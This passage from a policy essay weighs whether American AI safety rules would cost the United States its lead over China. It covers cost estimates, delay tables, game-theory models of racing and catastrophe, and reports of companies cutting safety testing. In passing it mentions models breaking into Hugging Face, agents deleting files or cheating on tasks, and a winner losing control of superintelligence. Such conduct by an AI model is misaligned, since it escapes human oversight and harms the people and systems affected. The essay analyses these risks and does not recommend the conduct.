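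He then compared this with America's advantage in computing power, which he put at ten times China's. If each training run costs 2 percent more, a developer with a fixed budget can train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times. Alexander equates the tenfold advantage with one to two years of progress, and on that scale one can turn the 2 percent into time:

log(1.02) ÷ log(10) ≈ 0.0086

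Multiplied by one to two years, that is a delay of about three to six days.

Safety rules would threaten the lead only if the estimate were badly wrong, though an error that large is possible. Alexander considers a case in which ten rules each add 10 percent to the cost of training, doubling it. The same formula then gives a delay of about three and a half to seven months, which is as long as the lead. A defender of premise 2 could therefore reasonably fear the accumulation of many rules more than any single rule, though the laws Alexander describes are far below that level.

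Alexander openly supports AI safety measures, and his figures are sensible but rough guesses. They also measure the burden in money, when part of it is lost time. A company with billions of dollars can easily pay for a test, but it cannot recover two weeks during which a finished model sat idle. Writing in 2025, Alexander thought China could at best hold the gap to a year or two, but America's advantage in computing power has given it a smaller lead in models than he expected. The delay from these laws would still be a matter of days, whether the lead is two years or three months.

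Alexander is more concerned about rules on how people use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required schools, hospitals and small businesses to check their AI systems for discrimination every year, notify everyone affected and let them appeal. Alexander thinks such duties could discourage many organizations from adopting AI at all, and he expects China to compete hardest on adoption. If he is right, politicians who worry about China should look first at these laws, which don't address catastrophic risk.

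Companies' voluntary delays are a useful check on estimates like Alexander's, because companies have every reason to avoid delays that would set them back too far. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Both companies accepted delays several times longer than the one Alexander's figures imply for SB 53 and RAISE, even though Moonshot was close behind them.

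### How far the evidence from environmental rules carries over

Much of the research on whether regulation hurts competitiveness concerns pollution, as Abiri acknowledges. He cites a 1995 article by Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde, who argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies into innovations that pay back some or all of the cost. He also cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small and that rules can encourage cleaner technology.

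The review is the more useful of the two for premise 2. For decades, companies predicted that environmental rules would drive industry abroad, and this mostly did not happen, which is a reason to discount similar predictions from an industry facing its first rules. The mechanism Porter and van der Linde described may also apply to AI. Pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that has to cut it may discover that it was wasting money. A developer that has to look for dangerous behavior may likewise find faults that would have annoyed its customers, such as an agent deleting files or cheating on its tasks.

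But a steel company that loses 1 percent of its sales to a foreign rival can win them back the next year. If AI has a finish line, a developer that reaches it a month late may not get another chance, and an average effect over many years and industries is a poor guide to the effect of that delay. The savings from a cleaner process can also take years to appear, too late to help in a race that a few months might decide. The studies are most relevant if AI turns out to be an ordinary industry, and in that case there would be no need to panic about a small lead.

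Abiri writes that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD rather than killing the car industry. But BYD is a Chinese company, and regulation may well help an industry as a whole without favoring the United States.

### Setting the delay against the lead

The wait that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 is the hardest case, because it is long enough to matter but still limited. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law, part of a wider plan, under which a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a shorter version at once. According to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research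 on making future models more capable.

A 60-day wait does not cost 60 days of progress. Researchers carry on during the wait with the previous model, which is only somewhat worse. If research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then a wait of W days costs

W × (1 − 1/k)

days of work at the new speed. With a model that makes research a quarter faster, k is 1.25 and a 60-day wait costs 12 days. If the model doubles the speed of research, the wait costs 30. The better AI becomes at AI research, the more each wait costs, which is what Amodei intends, since he wants to slow the process down just when it threatens to run away.

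The wait also applies to every new frontier model, so the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the total in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They used a model of how AI might speed up its own development, built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They thought these delays were too short, because Amodei himself had spoken of the value of an extra year or two.

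The table compares these delays with leads of three months (90 days) and seven months (210 days). It assumes that only American developers obey the rule and that Chinese developers continue at the same pace. A "halt" means all work towards the next model stops.

| Rule | Total delay | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing plans and reporting incidents | 3 to 6 days | At least 84 days left | At least 204 days left |
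| One halt of 14 days for testing | 14 days | 76 days left | 196 days left |
| A 14-day halt for each of six models | 84 days | 6 days left | 126 days left |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, as Gould and Bostock modelled it | 37 days | 53 days left | 173 days left |
| A 60-day wait, as Gould and Bostock modelled it | 126 days | 36 days behind | 84 days left |
| One halt of 90 days | 90 days | Level | 120 days left |
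| A 60-day halt for each of four models | 240 days | 150 days behind | 30 days behind |
| A one-year pause | 365 days | 275 days behind | 155 days behind |

Publishing and reporting duties barely reduce either lead, so premise 2 is false for them. The United States could also run a single two-week test without losing its lead, but six full two-week halts would use up nearly all of a three-month lead.

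Whether the United States would keep its lead under Amodei's wait depends on which estimate of that lead is right. A seven-month lead would survive the modelled delay of 126 days with nearly three months to spare, but a three-month lead would not. The delay would build up gradually until superintelligence arrived, so the United States could change the law if it saw China catching up. But lost days would do the most harm near the end, when research is fastest and a small lead may matter most. The law would also need to set rules for public releases. If a company sold its new model during the wait, a Chinese laboratory could use it for AI research while the company's own researchers could not.

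A long pause by the United States alone would cost it its lead, so premise 2 is true in that case. Some of those who most want a slowdown agree. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years, and he writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the American lead is nowhere near that long. He concludes that the two countries probably have to slow down together. Sacks would accept that the lead is too short for such a pause, but he concludes that the United States should not slow down at all.

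### How copying and theft shrink the lead

The table is based on the assumption that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, which is probably wrong. A company can question a rival's model millions of times and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the training data. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind the best American models at hacking. This is plausible, since American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, and training on refusals would teach a model little about hacking.

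Copying of this kind narrows the lead whether or not Congress passes safety rules. It also means that a delay would shorten the lead by less than the table implies, because a company that learns from American models has less to learn from when they arrive late. If half of any American delay passed on to China, the 126 days from a 60-day wait would take only 63 days off the lead, and even a three-month lead would not disappear. Nobody has measured the real share, and it would be smaller if the wait applied only to a company's internal use of a model it had already released. But politicians who say that China is merely copying cannot also assume that China would keep advancing at full speed during an American delay.

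A spy who steals the weights of America's best model can erase its lead overnight, at least until the next model is ready. No safety test could set the country back as much in one day. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights, and calls it the strictest law on AI cybersecurity. Disclosure does not stop a thief, but it may shame a careless company into improving its security. If that prevented even one theft from a company three months ahead, it would save about 90 days, compared with the three to six days lost to the reporting duties.

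## How racing can raise the risk of catastrophe

Premise 3, that a US win is worth the added risk of hurrying, amounts to the claim that Δw × V > Δr × C. Both Δw, the improvement in the odds of winning, and Δr, the increase in the chance of catastrophe, depend on how China responds. If Chinese developers hurry just as much, the two countries may have the same odds of winning as before and a greater chance of disaster. This is the main reply to premise 3, and researchers have modeled it formally since at least 2013. Past arms races could also lead to war or to defeat by a rival, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI race adds the danger that nobody controls the winning weapon.

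### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the think tank RAND, sets out one of the simplest models. Two countries simultaneously choose between a careful pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, the careful country is first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country hurries, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the danger this creates.

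In this invented example, A is 100, B is 20 and x is a quarter. A catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 200, and hurrying brings a 5 percent chance of one, so c is 10. Each cell gives the American payoff first.

| | China is careful | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **US hurries** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If China is careful, the United States gets a payoff of 70 by hurrying and 60 by being careful. If China hurries, the United States gets 50 by hurrying and 30 by being careful. The United States therefore hurries whatever China does, and China reasons the same way. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries get 50 when both could have had 60 by being careful.

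Now raise the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent, so that c is 30.

| | China is careful | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **US hurries** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

If China is careful, hurrying now brings the United States 50 instead of 60, so each country prefers restraint if the other holds back. The United States still does better by hurrying if China hurries. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both hurry. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do, and so partly on whether each can check what the other is doing.

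The game changes when the danger outweighs the advantage of hurrying alone, which is

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) = 0.25 × 80 = 20.

A cost of 20 corresponds to a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The threshold falls if second place becomes more valuable. If the loser could copy the winner's AI within months, raising B to 80, hurrying alone would gain only 5, and even a 5 percent chance of catastrophe would make this an assurance game.

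In both tables, the United States gains 20 by hurrying when China is already hurrying. The size of the danger doesn't change this, because a second hurried programme adds no danger beyond what the first creates. This is a formal version of the argument that "China will build it anyway". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar but bleaker conclusion, that competitors race however large the catastrophe would be, because it would hurt winner and loser alike.

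The case for hurrying depends on the second programme adding no risk, which is doubtful. If each hurried programme had an independent 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, two would have a chance of about 28 percent. Each country's payoff would then be only 4.5 if both hurried, and the United States would do better by staying careful and accepting a payoff of 10. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption of no added risk among the limits of their model.

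They also consider a game with many rounds, in which the countries profit from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. The probability that it does not arrive in a given round is p. With the payoffs in the first table, two countries that each commit to a fixed pace can both stay careful only if careful development earns at least 10 × (1 − p)/p more per round than hurrying. That minimum is about 1.1 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and 10 if it has a 50 percent chance. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that letting the risks accumulate during the race could create conditions for cooperation.

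### How much danger it takes

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, compares building superintelligence with nobody building it. Call the value of winning W and the loss from doom D, and let q be the chance that the winner loses control. If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD, and restraint is worth nothing. Restraint is better when

q > W/(W + D).

If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of doom exceeds 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post replied to Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. Ash is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good. But a commenter noted that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might privately put a very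 high value on winning.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) also argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States stops. A lower estimate would give the United States more reason to stop, so doubts about premise 1 also weaken premise 3.

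Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one country to be ahead. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure they draw from surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses avoids that risk but loses speed. They express the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two equal countries competing for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, with only a moderate role for luck, their formulas give these results:

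- Below about 1.6 times the prize, both countries race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

Now suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both follow the same policy. Once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4 times the value of winning, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it would still win 62 percent of the time if it paused while its rival raced. The rival keeps racing until the harm reaches 3.6 times the value of winning. Between those figures, the rival races while the leader pauses. China could therefore exploit an American pause in this model, as some American officials fear, but the leader still does better by pausing.

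These results depend on the 15 percent and on how bad the leaders think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, cite polls, expert warnings and new safety institutes as signs that concern is rising. For a president who believes the danger is a hoax, c is zero and two countries that both hurry do as well as two that are both careful, so he is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

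### "Racing to the Precipice"

In the models described so far, a country is either careful or not. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential model from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each team chooses how much safety to give up.

Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In terms of premise 3, e is V divided by C.

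Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

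se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives a value of s above 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams, μ = 1.5 and e = 1, s is 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If e is 0.5 instead, both teams choose full safety.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

For two teams with e = 1, this is half of x. Weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford more care. The chance of disaster is

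1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

as long as μ is no greater than en − e + 1. In the two-team case that is 1 − 3/6, or 50 percent.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, and winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

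s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

A leader that is 0.4 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. If e is 0.5, it can choose 0.8, which lowers the chance to 20 percent. The last column of this table averages over all possible gaps.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
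|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Three teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Halving the enmity lowers the danger in every column, and adding a third team raises it. A larger μ makes the race safer because differences in skill then matter more than what a team can gain by cutting safety. The danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Whether knowing a rival's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own depends on enmity and μ. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

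Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and that each unit of safety slows the team by the same amount, so their percentages are not forecasts.

The variable e measures how bad a team thinks a rival's success would be compared with a disaster. Someone who thinks extinction would be a hundred times worse than a Chinese lead has an e of 0.01. If both sides thought so and knew each other's capability, the leader could choose full safety with a capability gap of just 0.01. In this model, competition becomes deadly when the teams fear a rival's success almost as much as a disaster. A politician who persuades both countries that losing would destroy everything they value therefore makes the race more dangerous.

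### What the rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. If two countries have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A country that is 0.1 ahead wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 99 percent when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a country gains more by cutting safety.

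Whether information about a rival makes a race more dangerous depends on how decisive a small lead is, which the model calls m. Two countries that learn they are far apart may relax, while two that learn they are close may cut safety sharply. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, knowing the rival's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if m is above 6, and safer if it is below. Anyone can compare released American and Chinese models, so the rivals already know a good deal about each other. Whether that is dangerous depends on whether the AI race has a finish line and a small lead would decide who wins.

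Secrecy looks worse in a model where competitors can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium they find. If it is moderate, the firms might race or pace themselves, and if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it harder for them to slow down together. The result depends on firms recognizing the danger and caring about their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

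### Spending safety on speed

Better safety research doesn't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys now can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one it understands better.

In one example, e is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold off while one is still ahead. Between roughly 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can still wait. Below 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have. Researchers who cut this chance from 18 to 16 percent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because the states would take a risk they had previously avoided. Once both are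 deploying their most powerful versions, any further improvement in safety helps.

Better safety research can increase the danger because states know the risk and may be more willing to deploy a technology when that risk falls. If they are hostile enough to deploy it anyway, the research is more likely to reduce the danger. American and Chinese companies already release models every few months, so the perverse effect may be less of a worry for AI than for a weapon that both sides have so far refused to use.

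### Races between companies

Several models from 2026 look at races between companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories going from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, when the laboratories race, they take 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each can use to make AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent.

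Each laboratory gets the full benefit of reaching advanced AI sooner but counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the rest of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on its two rivals. Competing to be first is another reason to hurry, and in Gan's main case it is the stronger one. If one laboratory slows down alone, the others slow down less than it does, so the industry gets only part of the benefit.

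Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and calculates the effect of the rule. The result depends mainly on the assumption that AI becomes safer with time. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would mainly prolong exposure to dangerous systems.

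In Gan's model, the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the assumed level, would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 54 percent. Complete openness would reduce the risk much more, because if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Chinese companies' open-weight releases fall well short of that, since they come with a delay and the companies keep some of their research private.

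*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources and finds that dividing those resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms in the model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A race among companies is therefore weak evidence that they expect AGI to turn out well.

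### Whether a large lead makes the leader safer

A defender of premise 3 can use some of these results. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take as much care over safety as its lead allows, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that is well ahead has more reason to pause. On this view, the United States should hurry now, or hold China back with chip controls, and use its lead to work on safety later.

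A lead improves safety, however, only if the leader at some point uses it to take precautions, and someone who opposes every safety rule never does. A lead over China also gives an American company little room for caution if another American company is close behind. In the formula s = Δ/e, Δ is the gap between the top two teams, and both are American. If OpenAI and Anthropic are a few weeks apart, neither can take three months for safety work without risking losing ground to the other, even if China is seven months behind. A rule that applied to all American developers would let them use the lead over China to slow down together.

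A lead may also make the country behind more reckless. Stafford and colleagues found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader if hostility is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a chance of winning. The laggard may deploy a system it barely understands because it expects to lose otherwise, whereas if it caught up, it could compete with a version it understood better. A laggard with no real chance tends to give up, which is safer than a close race. China looks more like a laggard with a chance, since it has capable models a few months behind the best.

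Experiments offer a little support for the claim that racing raises risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a game led players to develop unsafely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game, in which a player moves forward 1 step in a round by developing safely and 1.5 by developing unsafely. Unsafe development always brings a larger reward within the round, because the danger builds up and takes effect only at the end. Players in a laboratory game have little at stake, though, so the experiments are weak evidence about governments.

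### What the models leave open

The probability of catastrophe is an input to these models, so they can't be used to estimate it. The 15 percent, the 75 percent and the certain disaster for a team without precautions are all assumptions. If hurrying added only a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the cost c in the RAND model would be 0.2, and two countries that both raced would do almost as well as two that were both careful. Someone who thinks the danger is that small can accept the mathematics and still favor racing.

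Most of the models also assume that the competitors are equally good at safety, which leaves out the argument that the United States should race because Chinese developers are less careful. Suppose a Chinese system would have a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster whatever anyone else did, and an American team could finish first only by raising its own risk from 10 percent to 30. By hurrying, the Americans would cut the danger from 50 percent to 30. This is the best formal case for premise 3, but it works only if the Chinese developers are both much less careful and close enough to win, and the Americans can't win at a safer pace.

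Abraham and colleagues mention two other reasons racing might be less attractive than their model implies. A hasty developer might cause a small accident and provoke a public backlash that slows it down. The second country might also gain more from copying the first than from winning.

### Companies that cut safety work

There is some evidence that AI companies have cut safety work to keep up with rivals. In March 2023, according to the New York Times, two Google employees who reviewed its AI products tried to stop the launch of its chatbot, Bard, because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google launched it that month, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rivals were OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, both American. Bard was far too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the case is evidence only of how companies behave under pressure.

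The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic harm into about a week to meet a May 2024 launch date. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to get ahead of Google. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that several prominent safety researchers left leading laboratories that year because they thought commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety.

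In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. The newspaper described pressure to keep a competitive edge and named Meta, Google and xAI, all American companies, as rivals. Chinese competition may have added to the pressure, since DeepSeek had released R1 three months earlier.

In January 2025, Sam Altman responded to DeepSeek's R1 model by welcoming the company as a competitor and saying that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. He did not say that OpenAI would shorten safety tests to do so. In the cases where journalists identified the rivals whose competition led companies to reduce safety work, those rivals were American.

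Competition has not always prevailed. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted their voluntary delays of 2026 although each had American rivals close behind.

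## What winning the race would secure

A race that raises the risk of catastrophe could still be worth running if winning were valuable enough. In the inequality for premise 3, V is the value of an American lead over a Chinese one. V would be modest if the winner only had better AI for a year or two, but enormous if the winner could use that time to gain lasting power over everyone else.

### How a lead could become dominance

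Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority, in technology and other things, "to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep that position indefinitely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also describe a weaker kind of superiority, "subnuclear dominance". A country that had it might be able to wreck a rival's power grid with a sudden cyberattack, but it would still have to fear the rival's nuclear missiles.

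A lead of a few months would become a decisive strategic advantage only if all of these things were true:

- AI improves so quickly that a few months separate ordinary systems from overwhelming ones.
- The leader turns its better models into military power before the rival catches up.
- That military power can prevent nuclear retaliation.
- The rival neither steals the leader's models nor disables its data centers.
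- The leader keeps control of its own AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI climbing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that AI would quickly bring military dominance. On that view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to build.

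Nuclear retaliation is probably the hardest obstacle. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads. An American first strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave about 30, enough to destroy many cities. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear force even against superintelligence.

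Government spies could plausibly steal from AI companies. On a five-level scale of computer security, only the top level can stop the best-funded government spies, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three.

If each of the five conditions had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time. In reality they are connected, because very fast progress would make it easier to invent new weapons before a rival caught up but harder to keep control of the AI that invented them.

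### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead in AI could bring dominance. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed the result to the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in technology such as guided bombs and sensors.

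Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a two-year lead would amount to 20 years of technology, about the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A lead of three to seven months, which seems plausible today, would amount to only two and a half to six years. That would help in a war but would hardly leave China helpless. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could still be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, but progress would have to be much faster than ten times the normal pace.

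He also thinks superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

Aschenbrenner's strongest argument concerns what a dictator could do with such a system. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a coup. Robots that always obeyed would remove that check, so a dictatorship might last forever. He wants the free world to win because it can correct its mistakes, not because American values are superior, and he says he doesn't know what the right values are. This is a better version of the values claim than Senator Cruz's, and if it is right, V is very large.

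An American victory would not necessarily prevent a permanent dictatorship in China, because the Chinese government could police its own citizens with AI models that are two years old. The United States could stop this only by keeping such models out of China or by using its superiority to force a change of government. Preventing China from dominating other countries is therefore a stronger reason to win the race than preventing dictatorship within China.

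In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a plan for gaining and using a lead in AI. A coalition of democracies, which he called an entente, would get ahead partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* calls the essay one of the most sophisticated accounts of what it would mean for AI to go well.

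Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and bad for American security, whatever one's ethics or geopolitical views. He argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that nobody knows how to control AGI, so both sides would lose if either built it. A critic in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies when the American military answers to a president who has recently invaded another country. The entente would depend on its most powerful member staying democratic and sharing the benefits as promised, and Amodei could not guarantee either.

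Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a case for leading in AI that doesn't depend on world domination. In one of the two possible futures it describes, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and are winning customers around the world on price. Anthropic says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI.

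The best example of the benefit of leading is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations in April 2026, and the makers of Firefox used it to help fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average in 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Chinese government hackers could have used those flaws before anyone repaired them. A lead of a few months would have been enough for this. But the benefit is limited, so it could justify only a very small added risk of extinction.

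Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, believes that a large advantage in chips will produce a lasting lead in models. It cites a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Abiri had already disputed this reasoning, pointing out that private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI without producing a lasting gap between the models. Anthropic answers that Chinese companies kept up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and copying American models. If so, stricter enforcement might lengthen the lead, though nobody can be sure it would reach 12 months.

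### Spending the lead on safety

Both Aschenbrenner and Anthropic think a longer lead would make AI safer. Aschenbrenner writes that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were under control. After that delay, a two-year lead would shrink to 18 months, but a two-month lead would leave the country four months behind, so he thinks it would almost certainly not stop.

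Anthropic similarly argues that if Chinese models are close behind, companies will feel pressure to release products without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It also thinks China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is well ahead.

Export controls are central to this plan because they lengthen the lead by slowing China, without requiring American developers to hurry. A supporter of the plan can therefore also support safety rules, as Amodei does. He thinks a short lead should be lengthened so that the country has time for more precautions.

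A lead in the AI race does not make AI safer if nobody can make a developer stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays below the level that safety research can handle. Tests can show when a developer is about to pass that level, but they are of little use if the developer will continue anyway.

Some supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing AI development would also slow their work. This is partly true, because a weak model may not show the faults of a strong one. But if racing doubles the pace of AI progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that better technical methods can't by themselves prevent a war or stop someone from seizing power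 with an obedient AI system.

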